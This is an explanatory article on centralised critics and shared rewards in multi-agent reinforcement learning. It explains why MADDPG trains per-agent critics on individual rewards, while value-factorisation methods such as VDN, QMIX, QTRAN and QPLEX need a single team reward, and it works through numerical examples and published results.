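# Centralised value functions and shared rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

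## What is a centralised value function, and what problem does it solve?

A centralised value function is a learned estimate of future reward that uses what several agents observe or do, whereas an ordinary value function uses one agent's experience. It is used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learners, such as robots in one warehouse, players in a video game or trading programs in a market. It is mainly used during training, when it draws on information from all the agents. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. The centralised value function is meant to stabilise learning when each agent's surroundings keep changing because the others are learning too.

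### One agent: policy, return and value

An agent is a learner that observes, acts and receives a reward, which is a single number, at each time step. The state is the full condition of the environment at that step. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, possibly with noise. For example, a card player sees their own hand but not the other players' hands. A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. It usually gives a probability for each action, with π(a | s) being the probability of action a in state s.

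The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of its rewards over time. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% as much as the same reward now. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives a second interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the probability that the process stops after each step. For example, a rover whose battery fails with probability 0.05 per step has γ = 0.95.

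Two value functions summarise what a policy is worth. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Each can stand in for the other one step later, because

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. This recursion, the Bellman equation, lets an agent learn from single steps without waiting for the end of an episode.

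The rover can use Q to choose between two routes to its base. Driving down a steep slope gives it an even chance of arriving (+10) or wrecking itself (−10), so Q(start, slope) is 0. The other route takes longer and carries a smaller risk of getting stuck, and its value is above 0. A rover that maximises expected return therefore takes the longer route.

### Several agents: the Markov game and the team problem

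The general model for many agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. At each step, every agent i picks an action aᵢ, and together these form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The environment then moves from state s to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and agent i receives the reward rᵢ = Rᵢ(s, a). Both the next state and each agent's reward therefore depend on the actions of all the agents.

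Each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ. The agents' reward functions may be exact opposites, as in chess, or identical, or partly in conflict. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which robots collect items. In one version, every robot receives +1 whenever any robot collects an item; in another, only the robots that collected it receive the reward. These are different games, even though the grid, moves and items are the same. Because rewards can differ between agents, value functions are also indexed by agent, so Vᵢ and Qᵢ estimate the return of agent i.

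The cooperative special case has a long name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, and everyone shortens it to Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, places it among the partially observable games as the subclass in which all agents have the same reward:

R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ.

At each step, every agent receives the same reward, called the shared reward or team reward. Each agent still has its own policy and sees only its own observations. Because all agents receive the same rewards, they also have the same return, so a single joint value function gives the expected return for the whole team. Computing the best policy for one fully informed agent over a finite horizon takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, but solving a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case,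 because each agent must act well using different partial information.

### Best for the team, or stable?

The goal in a Dec-POMDP is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return. When agents have different rewards, there is no single return to maximise, and the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. We can check for one by computing each agent's best response to the others' fixed policies and seeing whether it beats that agent's current policy.

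The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the two goals can differ. In the textbook's example, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. Each agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both would be better off if they both cooperated, but mutual cooperation is unstable because either agent could raise its reward from −1 to 0 by defecting.

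If each agent instead receives the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation gives each agent −2, a lone defection −5 and mutual defection −6. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does. The available actions are the same, but this is a different game with a different solution, which tells us little about how the players would behave under their original rewards.

With a shared reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because any change that helped one agent would help all of them. But an equilibrium can still be worse than the best joint policy. Suppose two agents both receive 10 if they pick the same one of two options and 0 otherwise. If each tosses a coin, they average 5, and neither can improve on that by changing its own policy alone, so they are in equilibrium at half the return they could have.

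### What goes wrong when each agent learns alone

The simplest way to train many agents is independent learning. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the others as part of its environment. But this environment keeps changing, because the other agents are learning too.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, suppose a win gives a reward of +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Agent 1 learns a value for each of its own actions, so Q(Rock) is its estimate of the average reward for playing Rock. That average depends on how often agent 2 plays each action. It is 0 if agent 2 plays all three equally often, but falls to 0.2 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.4 if agent 2 plays Paper 60% of the time and Rock and Scissors 20% each. If agent 2 instead plays Scissors 60% of the time and Rock and Paper 20% each, the average rises to 0.4.

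| Agent 2's policy | Average reward for Rock | Rock against Rock | Rock against Paper | Rock against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper 60%, others 20% each | −0.4 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Scissors 60%, others 20% each | +0.4 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The value of Rock has changed even though agent 1's behaviour and the rules have not. This is an example of non-stationarity, where an agent's environment appears to change because the other agents are still learning. Agent 1's estimate also lags behind the change. If it moves Q(Rock) a tenth of the way towards each new reward, the estimate will have reached only about −0.26 on average after ten plays of Rock following agent 2's switch to Paper, and by then agent 2 may have changed its strategy again.

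The last three columns stay the same whatever policy agent 2 adopts, because agent 2's action is now an input. Q₁(Rock, Paper) is always −1 and Q₁(Rock, Scissors) is always +1. Albrecht and colleagues use this game to illustrate that a value that leaves out the other player's action can average out to 0 and look uninformative, while a value over joint actions gives the result of each pair of actions.

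The same holds in games with many states. From the viewpoint of agent i alone, the chance of reaching s′ is

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the others, the sum runs over those actions and the product runs over the other agents j. T is a fixed fact about the environment. The policies πⱼ are not, so Tᵢ drifts whenever anyone else learns. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, built their method, MADDPG, on the remedy: given the actions of all agents, the environment is stationary even while the policies change, because the next state depends on the actions and not on the rules that produced them.

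Non-stationarity is especially harmful to algorithms that learn from stored experience. The textbook's example is a chess player whose weak opening works until the opponent learns to counter it. The old wins stay in the player's memory, so learning from them keeps reinforcing an opening that now loses.

Including the other agents' actions in Qᵢ solves only part of the problem. In a game with many steps, the joint action determines the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state, but Qᵢ also includes later rewards, which depend on how all the agents will act from then on. The estimate of Qᵢ must therefore still be updated as their policies change. An agent learning alone has a milder form of this problem, because its own improving policy changes the values it is trying to estimate. Including the joint action does remove the confusion about the current step, where an independent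 learner cannot tell a bad action from a good one that happened to coincide with bad actions by the others.

### Actor, critic and centralised training

An agent that chose its actions by consulting a joint value function Q₁(a₁, a₂) would need to know the other agent's move before making its own. Actor-critic learning avoids this problem by separating the policy (the actor), which chooses actions, from the value function (the critic), which is used only to improve the policy.

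1. The actor takes in the current state or observation and draws an action from its probabilities.
2. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
3. The critic compares its old estimate V(s) with the fresher one, r + γV(s′). If V(s) was 5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and V(s′) is 6, the fresher estimate is 6.4 and the difference is +1.4.
4. The critic shifts V(s) towards 6.4. The actor makes the action it took more likely, in proportion to the +1.4; a negative difference would have made the action less likely.

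After training, the critic has no further work to do and only the actor remains. So the critic may use information that the actor will never have. This is the idea of centralised training with decentralised execution, or CTDE: use everyone's information in training, while each agent acts on its own observations afterwards. A critic that sees the observations or actions of all agents, or the full state, is a centralised critic. The rule for improving agent i's actor shows the division of labour:

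improvement direction for agent i = average of [ Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) × ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) ].

∇ log πᵢ is the change in the actor's parameters that makes action aᵢ more likely. The critic Qᵢ takes in every agent's action, along with x, which in the simplest case is the list of all agents' observations. The actor πᵢ takes in only its own observation, oᵢ.

For example, in a small game from the textbook, a speaker can see which of three landmarks is the target but cannot move, while a listener can move and see the landmarks but does not know the target. The speaker sends a number from 1 to 3, and both receive the same reward for getting the listener to the right place. Early in training, the number does not yet mean anything, so a critic needs the speaker's observations as well as the listener's to estimate whether the listener's position is good. In the textbook's experiment, agents with critics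 that received both sets of observations reached higher returns than agents that learned independently. During execution, the listener still relied only on the number to identify the target.

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE) to work on planning for teams, where one planner worked out a solution for the whole group and gave each member a part. He says nobody has defined CTDE formally, and he counts as CTDE any use in training of information that is missing in execution. His 2026 text still describes it as the most common approach. The alternatives are independent learning and a single central controller that chooses every agent's action. Such a controller needs constant communication, and its set of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A centralised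 critic differs from this controller because it estimates how well the separate policies perform, each with its limited view, rather than what a controller with everyone's information could achieve.

### Whose reward, which inputs, how many critics

The word "centralised" describes only what goes into the critic. Anyone who builds one has two further decisions to make.

A critic with centralised inputs can predict either the shared reward of a team or the reward of a single agent, such as one firm's profit. This choice determines what the actors learn to maximise, and it can reverse which action they learn to take, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

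The critic can take as input the observations of all agents, their histories, their actions, the true state, or a mixture. More input is not automatically better, and replacing the histories with the true state can do harm. Amato gives an example in which a tiger is behind one of two doors, and agents can listen for it, imperfectly, before they open a door. A critic that receives only the true state has just two values, one for each position of the tiger. Listening changes neither value, so the critic gives no credit for it, and the actors learn to open a door without listening. A critic that receives the histories along with the state does not have this bias.

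When agents share a reward, one critic is enough, since every agent's critic would estimate the same return. If they have their own rewards, the returns differ and each agent needs its own estimate. Lowe and colleagues contrast MADDPG, which trains a critic for each agent and so allows for conflicting rewards, with COMA, developed at the same time for battles in the video game StarCraft, which trains one critic for all agents. The number of critics does not show whether agents share a reward, though, because a team can have a critic per agent and train them all on the same shared reward.

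## Does MADDPG assume a shared reward?

MADDPG does not assume a shared reward. It trains one critic per agent, and each critic learns from that agent's own reward. Lowe and colleagues write that the agents can therefore have "arbitrary reward structures, including conflicting rewards in a competitive setting". OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017), also gives the separate critics as the reason it covers agents with opposed rewards. A researcher can still train a team with MADDPG by giving every agent the same reward, but the algorithm doesn't require it.

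### How the algorithm works

MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, extends DDPG, a single-agent method for continuous actions, such as how hard to push. A DDPG actor, written μ, is deterministic, meaning it produces one action from an observation instead of a probability for each action. The critic is a neural network that takes the action as an input, so we can calculate how much its estimate of the return would change if the action changed slightly. If pushing 0.01 harder raises the estimate by 0.03, the slope is 3, and the actor learns to push harder.

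MADDPG gives each agent i its own actor, μᵢ(oᵢ), and its own centralised critic, Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), where x contains all the agents' observations.

1. Each agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise: aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ) + noise. Without the noise, a deterministic actor would never try anything new.
2. The program stores what happened in a replay buffer, a memory of up to a million past steps. Each entry has the form (x, x′, a₁, …, aₙ, r₁, …, rₙ), where x′ is what the agents observe next. It holds a separate reward for every agent.
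3. For each agent i, the program draws a random batch of entries and computes a target for the critic, yᵢ = rᵢ + γQ′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′ₙ), where a′ⱼ = μ′ⱼ(o′ⱼ). The a′ⱼ are the actions that the agents' recent policies would choose next, whatever the agents did at the time. The critic's parameters then change so as to reduce the average of (Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) − yᵢ)².
4. Actor i moves in the direction given by the average of [∇μᵢ(oᵢ) × ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ)]. The second factor is the slope of Qᵢ with respect to agent i's own action, taken at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ), while the other agents' actions stay as they are in the buffer.
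5. The networks marked with a prime are slow copies called target networks. After each round, every copy moves 1% of the way towards the network it copies: θ′ᵢ ← 0.01θᵢ + 0.99θ′ᵢ, where θ stands for a network's parameters. The copies keep the target in step 3 from jumping whenever the critic changes.

Rewards enter the learning only in step 3, where critic i uses only rᵢ from the entry. One of the original test tasks is a chase, whose rules are in OpenAI's public code, *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*. When a predator touches the prey, each predator receives +10 and the prey receives −10. Suppose a predator's target critic estimates the value of the next step as 20 and the prey's estimates it as −18. With γ = 0.95, as in the original experiments, the same stored step gives the predator a target of 10 + 19 = 29 and the prey a target of −10 − 17.1 = −27.1. The predators are a team because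 they all receive the same reward, but the prey receives a different one, so the game as a whole is not a team game.

A smaller example shows what a single reward would do here. A pursuer and an evader each pick a point on a line, a₁ and a₂, and the game ends. The pursuer's reward is −(a₁ − a₂)² and the evader's is +(a₁ − a₂)². At a₁ = 0.2 and a₂ = 0.5, the slope of the pursuer's value with respect to a₁ is +0.6, so the pursuer moves right, towards the evader. The slope of the evader's value with respect to a₂ is also +0.6, so the evader moves right too, away from the pursuer. If both received the sum of the two rewards, that sum would be 0 at every pair of points, so both slopes would be 0 and neither agent would learn anything.

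### What MADDPG does assume

MADDPG needs every agent's observations and actions during training. A simulator can supply these, but rivals in a live market would have to disclose them to one another. Agents do not need to disclose their rewards, because critic i uses only agent i's reward. Later work has kept this feature. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, a 2025 paper that removes the central training phase, assumes that each agent alone has access to its reward function.

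Step 3 also needs the other agents' policies, because it uses the actions they would take next. If those policies are not available, agent i can learn a copy of each, training it to give high probability to the actions that the other agent took. Lowe and colleagues tried this on the speaker-and-listener task. The speaker's copy of the listener's policy stayed fairly inaccurate, yet the agents succeeded as often as agents with the true policies, and training was not much slower. This was one cooperative task with two agents, and the copies were still trained on the other agent's observations and actions.

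Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, point out that this need for policies comes from MADDPG's particular formula and not from centralised critics in general. COMA has a centralised critic but does not need them. MADDPG needs them because its critic learns from a replay buffer, and the next actions recorded there came from policies that the agents have since changed. A critic that learns only from fresh experience can use the next actions that the agents actually took.

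Step 4 relies on a gradient, so it needs continuous actions. For discrete messages, Lowe and colleagues used Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth substitute.

Amato also criticises MADDPG for having its actors respond only to the latest observation. An agent with a partial view usually does better if it remembers earlier ones. He considers this easy to fix by giving histories instead of single observations to the actors and the critic.

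### The original experiments

The 2017 experiments used a two-dimensional simulated world where a few agents move among landmarks. In two tasks, cooperative communication and cooperative navigation, the agents share a reward. In the others, the two sides have different rewards. The main comparison is with DDPG applied independently to each agent, so each critic receives only its own agent's observations and actions.

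Cooperative communication is the speaker-and-listener game, in which only the speaker knows the target. After 25,000 episodes of training, MADDPG's listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes and DDPG's in 32.0%. The other independent methods reached it in 13.6% to 24.8%. Their listeners learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. According to OpenAI, this is hard to undo because a speaker whose listener ignores it gets no feedback on whether its messages are right. Forcing the listener to use the messages did not help, since the speaker still could not learn which messages were useful.

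In cooperative navigation, agents must cover all the landmarks without colliding. With three agents, MADDPG cut collisions from 0.375 to 0.209 per episode and the average distance to a landmark from 1.858 to 1.767. With six agents, the distances were nearly equal (3.350 and 3.345), and collisions fell only from 1.585 to 1.366.

For the competitive tasks, Lowe and colleagues trained each side with either method and matched the sides against each other. In physical deception, two cooperating agents try to reach one of two landmarks without revealing to an adversary which one is the target. In predator-prey, three predators chase a prey that is 30% faster than they are. In covert communication, Alice sends Bob a message using a key they share, while Eve listens and tries to reconstruct the message.

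| Cooperating side | Opponent | Deception: team / adversary reaches target | Predator-prey: touches per episode | Covert: Bob / Eve correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% / 39.2% | 11.0 | 96.5% / 52.1% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% / 16.4% | 16.1 | 96.8% / 44.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% / 59.0% | 10.3 | 65.3% / 64.3% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% / 38.6% | 9.4 | 92.7% / 67.6% |

The clearest result is in the deception task, where teams trained with MADDPG reached the target more often than teams trained with DDPG, whichever adversary they faced. The gap was larger with four agents and four landmarks. There, the team reached the target 81.5% of the time when both sides used MADDPG and 18.4% of the time when both used DDPG.

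For predator-prey, Lowe and colleagues compare MADDPG predators chasing DDPG prey, which made 16.1 touches per episode, with DDPG predators chasing MADDPG prey, which made 10.3. That comparison changes both sides at once. Against the same DDPG prey, DDPG predators made 9.4 touches, far fewer than the MADDPG predators' 16.1. Against MADDPG prey, MADDPG predators made 11.0 and DDPG predators 10.3. When the prey was twice as fast as the predators, touches became rare, and DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey more often than MADDPG predators did (0.298 against 0.202 touches per episode). These averages come from only three training runs per setting, with no measure of spread, so the small gaps mean little.

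The 52.4% and 25.1% quoted for covert communication are the gaps between Bob's accuracy and Eve's when Eve trained with DDPG. The gap was 96.8 − 44.4 = 52.4 points when Alice and Bob trained with MADDPG, and 92.7 − 67.6 = 25.1 points when they trained with DDPG. When Eve trained with MADDPG instead, the DDPG pair's lead fell to 1.0 point, but the MADDPG pair still led by 44.4. Eve's accuracy against the MADDPG pair was then 52.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two possible messages.

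These results concern the critic's inputs. They do not test the choice of reward, because Lowe and colleagues never compared individual and shared rewards on the same task. In the peer reviews published by NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, reviewers identified other gaps. One wanted comparisons with a single DDPG controller for all agents and with other centralised critics, as well as with independent DDPG.

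Another reviewer objected to the theoretical argument for the method, in which N agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and receive a reward only if all of them choose 1. A single trial then pushes the policies in the right direction with probability 0.5ᴺ, or about one in a thousand for ten agents. The reviewer argued that any algorithm would need exponentially many trials to see one success. This objection is fair, because a critic that sees every action can help relate a reward to the agents' actions but can't make the first reward arrive sooner.

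### Policy ensembles for competitive play

An agent that trains against one opponent can learn to exploit that opponent's habits and then fail when the opponent changes. Lowe and colleagues' remedy is to give each agent K separate sub-policies. At the start of each episode, the program picks one at random for each agent, who plays it throughout. Each sub-policy has its own replay buffer, and the agent's objective is its average return over all K:

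Jₑ(μᵢ) = (1/K) × Σ (agent i's expected return when it plays sub-policy k), summed over k = 1, …, K.

Each agent trains against a mixture of opponents, so it gains less from a strategy that works against only one of them. Each agent's objective is still its own return.

With two or three sub-policies per agent, ensembles beat single policies in all three tasks, but mostly for one side. In predator-prey, predators and prey collided 0.201 times per episode when both sides had single policies, and 0.125 times when the prey had an ensemble. Giving the predators the ensemble instead raised collisions only to 0.211. In physical deception, an ensemble raised the adversary's time at the target from 4.25 frames to 5.55, while an ensemble for the deceiving team lowered it only to 4.10. In keep-away, where an adversary tries to push an agent off a landmark, an ensemble raised the adversary's time there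 from 7.94 frames to 8.35. One of the NIPS reviewers thought the ensembles were the paper's main contribution and complained that the paper gave little insight into why they work.

### Where the contrary belief may come from

The belief that MADDPG needs a shared reward may come partly from other methods that use centralised training. Corder, Vindiola and Decker (2019) reviewed these methods in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Inference* and found that most solve only cooperative tasks, with one reward for all agents. They chose MADDPG for their own work because each of its agents has its own critic and reward function.

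The wording can mislead readers too. In their conclusion, Lowe and colleagues refer to "a centralized critic" and to "Q" without the subscript i. A NIPS reviewer noticed the missing subscript and had to infer that the algorithm learns one value function per agent. OpenAI's announcement also mentions "the central critic" and explains only in the next sentence that every agent has one.

The best-known test tasks have collective rewards, which the code shows more explicitly than the paper. The OpenAI code marks some tasks as collaborative. In those tasks, it adds up the agents' individual rewards at each step and gives the total to every agent. Cooperative navigation, cooperative communication and a two-way version of cooperative communication are marked this way, and the competitive tasks are not. Suppose three agents each have a coverage reward of −1.5 and two of them collide, which lowers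 each of those two agents' rewards by 1. The individual rewards are then −2.5, −2.5 and −1.5, but all three agents receive −6.5. The environment adds up the rewards before any learning algorithm receives them. MADDPG still trains a separate critic for each agent on these tasks, but all the critics learn from the same reward.

Maisonhaute and colleagues note that Lowe and colleagues' MADDPG paper describes the navigation task's reward for covering landmarks as collective but does not say whether a collision penalises every agent or only those that collide. They classified the task as fully cooperative based on the released code. Their summary table therefore lists the rewards in Lowe and colleagues' paper as "Fully cooperative". That is correct for navigation, the only task they analyse, but someone who reads only the table could take it as a description of MADDPG itself.

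PettingZoo's *Simple Spread*, the maintained version of the same task, has a different default. Half of each agent's reward depends on how well the group covers the landmarks and half on that agent's own collisions, so rewards differ whenever some agents collide and others do not. Two experiments on "cooperative navigation" can therefore have different reward structures even if they run identical learning code. Cooperative benchmarks may reinforce the impression that MADDPG assumes a shared reward, because they don't show how an algorithm handles conflicting rewards. All 25 tasks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, a 2020 comparison of common algorithms, are cooperative.

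Teaching texts that cover only the cooperative case can also give the impression that MADDPG assumes a shared reward. Amato states that MADDPG learns separate critics to handle competing agents. His subject is teams, so he then presents a version with one shared critic and one joint reward r. This simplification is sensible because the critics in a team would all estimate the same return. Amato adds that few people still use MADDPG, although its centralised critic has spread widely. Many readers therefore probably know the method only from summaries like his.

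## Which methods do need a single team reward, and why?

VDN, QMIX and the methods built on them need a single team reward because they choose actions by Q-learning, without actors. In Q-learning, an agent learns a Q-function and takes the action with the highest value. A team can do this only if the same joint action is best for every agent, which is generally not the case when their rewards differ. COMA and the usual form of MAPPO also train on a team reward, but MAPPO never searches for a best joint action, so a small change lets it train on separate rewards.

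### One value per agent

In ordinary Q-learning, the program moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all the actions available in the next state. A team could use the same rule by treating its joint action as one big action. The maximum would then run over |A|ⁿ combinations for n agents with |A| actions each. The agents also could not use the result after training, because finding the best joint action takes everyone's observations.

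Value factorisation avoids both problems. Each agent i gets a small function Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), where hᵢ is its own history of observations and actions. A formula combines these into one joint value, Q_tot, and training adjusts Q_tot. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest Qᵢ.

This works only if the agents' separate choices add up to the team's best choice:

best joint action under Q_tot = (best a₁ under Q₁, …, best aₙ under Qₙ).

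Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) named this condition individual-global-max, or IGM, in *QTRAN*. When it holds, finding the maximum takes n separate searches, each over |A| actions. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each learner controls one unit, the largest team has 27 marines facing 30 enemies. Each marine has 36 actions: four moves, stop, a "no action" entry for dead units, and an attack on each enemy. That makes 36²⁷, or about 10⁴², joint actions. Under IGM, the program checks 27 × 36 = 972 values.

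### VDN: a sum

The simplest formula that satisfies IGM is addition. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, assume that

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

A sum is highest when each of its terms is highest, so each agent can maximise its own term. Training goes like this:

1. Each agent takes its own best action, or occasionally a random one. The program stores the step with the one reward r that the team received.
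2. Later, the program draws the step from memory and adds up the Qᵢ of the actions taken. Suppose Q₁ = 2 and Q₂ = 3, so Q_tot = 5.
3. It computes the target y = r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(h′ᵢ, a′ᵢ), with a separate maximum for each agent. If r = 1, γ = 0.9 and the two maxima are 2.5 and 3.5, then y = 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.
4. It changes both networks so as to shrink (y − Q_tot)². The error of +1.4 reaches both of them equally.

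No step uses a reward for agent 1 or agent 2, so Qᵢ is not agent i's expected return here, although it was in MADDPG. We could add 10 to every value of Q₁ and subtract 10 from every value of Q₂ without changing Q_tot or either agent's choice. Sunehag and colleagues state that they do not require the Qᵢ to be values for any particular reward.

The sum of per-agent values approximates the joint value well when the team reward splits into parts that each depend mostly on one agent. One example is the reward r₁(o₁, a₁) + r₂(o₂, a₂), which could arise in a team game where players see their own goals but not always their teammates'.

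### QMIX: any mixture that preserves the order

Many team rewards cannot be written as a sum of one term per agent. Suppose two agents each choose A or B and receive a shared reward of 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If this reward were such a sum, the two matching outcomes would have the same total reward as the two mismatched ones, but the totals are 8 (0 + 8) and 2 (1 + 1).

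QMIX, which first appeared in *QMIX* (2018), replaces the sum with a neural network, the mixing network. Its only restriction is that Q_tot must never fall when any Qᵢ rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

This is enough for IGM because Q_tot cannot go down when an agent switches to an action with a higher Qᵢ, so the agents' own best actions together maximise Q_tot. The mixing network can now represent the example above. If each Qᵢ is 0 for A and 1 for B, the network only has to map (0, 0) to 0, (0, 1) and (1, 0) to 1, and (1, 1) to 8.

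Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they build this in. The mixing network's weights must not be negative. Other small networks, called hypernetworks, take in the true state and produce those weights, with an absolute value at the end to keep them from going below zero. The state can therefore change Q_tot in any direction, while the effect of each Qᵢ stays non-negative. After training, the agents keep their Qᵢ and discard the rest. The target is

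y = r + γ max Q_tot(h′, s′, a′),

and the program finds the maximum by taking each agent's own best action and passing the resulting values through the mixing network.

A two-step game shows why an accurate Q_tot matters even when a rougher one ranks the actions correctly. Agent 1 first picks which of two games the pair will play. The first gives a reward of 7 whatever they do, and the second is the game above, where they can get 8. Rashid and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on 5,000 episodes of purely random play. VDN estimated the best outcome of the second game at 6.51 and the first game at about 7, so its agents would pick the first game and receive 7. QMIX estimated 8.00 for the second game and 7.00 for the first, so its agents would receive 8. VDN did rank B above A in the second game, but it undervalued that game, and the training target passed this error back to the value of agent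 1's earlier choice.

### A game that defeats both

Son and colleagues used a slightly larger game to show the limits of both formulas. Two agents each choose A, B or C, once. They receive 8 if both choose A, −12 if exactly one of them does, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained each method for 20,000 steps with random actions, so a lack of exploration could not explain a failure. These are some of the values it learned, with agent 1's action first:

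| Joint action | True reward | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN, sum of the Qᵢ | QTRAN, joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 8 | −5.42 | −8.08 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| A, B | −12 | −4.57 | −8.08 | 6.13 | −12.02 |
| B, A | −12 | −4.35 | −8.08 | 2.10 | −12.00 |
| B, B | 0 | −3.51 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| C, B | 0 | −3.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The VDN and QMIX agents avoid A and receive 0 instead of 8. When the team value is a sum of per-agent values, an action's value reflects its average reward against the actions the partner tried. A looks worse than B because, against a random partner, A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 and B earns (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4.

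Monotone mixing fails for a related reason. It forces each agent to rank its own actions in the same order whatever its partner does. No single order works here, because agent 1 should prefer A to B if agent 2 plays A (8 against −12), and B to A if agent 2 plays B (0 against −12). QMIX gave about −8 to all five joint actions that contain an A, which is the average of one 8 and four −12s.

In this game, though, QMIX's mixing network allowed a better fit than the one training reached. A function that gives 8 to (A, A) and −6 to everything else also satisfies the monotone rule, and with it both agents would choose A. Its squared errors over the nine joint actions add up to 288, compared with 320 for a function with −8 in those five places and 0 elsewhere.

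*QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses a harder version in which (B, B) and (C, C) give a reward of 6 instead of 0. Here the restriction to monotone functions itself causes the failure. Any monotone function that ranks (A, A) first has a squared error of at least 486, while one that ranks (B, B) first can have an error as low as 344, so minimising the error leads away from the best joint action. VDN and QMIX both failed to find (A, A) in an experiment that sampled all joint actions equally often.

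### What QTRAN, weighted QMIX and QPLEX change

QTRAN trains a separate, unrestricted network for the joint value and requires the sum of the Qᵢ to equal that value only at the joint action made up of each agent's own best action. Everywhere else, the sum must be at least as high as the joint value. When agents see only part of the state, a further network adds a correction that does not depend on their actions. In the table, the sum for (A, B) is 6.13 although the true reward is −12, but this does no harm because 6.13 is still below the 8.00 for (A, A).

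QTRAN's weakness is that it enforces these conditions with penalties in the training loss, so they may hold only roughly. Wang and colleagues found QTRAN the weakest of the methods they compared on 17 StarCraft battles, although it solved the small games. Amato points out that the QTRAN paper proves that the conditions guarantee IGM, but does not prove, as is commonly thought, that QTRAN can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM.

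*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) keeps the monotone mixing network but gives some errors less weight. A joint action that might be the best keeps a weight of 1, and the others get a smaller weight α. In the harder game, with α = 0.1 for everything except (A, A), the error of the fit that ranks (A, A) first falls from 486 to 48.6. The error of the fit that ranks (B, B) first falls only from 344 to about 265, because its biggest mistake is on (A, A), which keeps its full weight. Training now favours the fit that ranks the right action first, because its error is lower.

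Identifying the joint action that deserves full weight would require the search that factorisation avoids. One of the two practical versions by Rashid and colleagues instead gives full weight to any joint action whose value Q_tot currently underestimates. Both versions also train a second, unrestricted joint network and use it in the target to evaluate the actions that agents select with their Qᵢ. Rashid and colleagues prove that some α above 0 always recovers the best joint action, but only in an idealised case where every agent sees the full state and the program updates the value of every joint action exactly.

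Their experiments gave mixed results. In a chase with eight predators, where the team receives a reward of −2 when a predator attempts a capture alone, QMIX never earned a positive return, and both weighted versions solved the task faster than QTRAN. In a StarCraft battle called *corridor*, the weighted versions did worse than QMIX with extended exploration. Changing the design of the second network improved them considerably, so its original design was part of the problem.

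QPLEX gets around the restriction by splitting each Qᵢ into two parts. Vᵢ is the value of the agent's best action, and the advantage Aᵢ is how far the chosen action falls short of it. Aᵢ is 0 for the best action and never positive. The joint value is then, leaving out a rescaling step that uses the team's information,

Q_tot = Σ Vᵢ + Σ λᵢ(h, a) × Aᵢ, with every λᵢ > 0.

The weights λᵢ may depend on the whole joint action, which QMIX does not allow. In the original game, let the Vᵢ add up to 8 and let Aᵢ be 0 for A and −1 for B and C. For (A, B), λ₂ = 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. For (B, B), λ₁ = λ₂ = 4 gives 8 − 8 = 0. The formula matches the rewards exactly because the weight on the same −1 can change with the other agent's action. The maximum is still easy to find, because every term in the second sum is at most 0 and reaches 0 at the agent's own best action.

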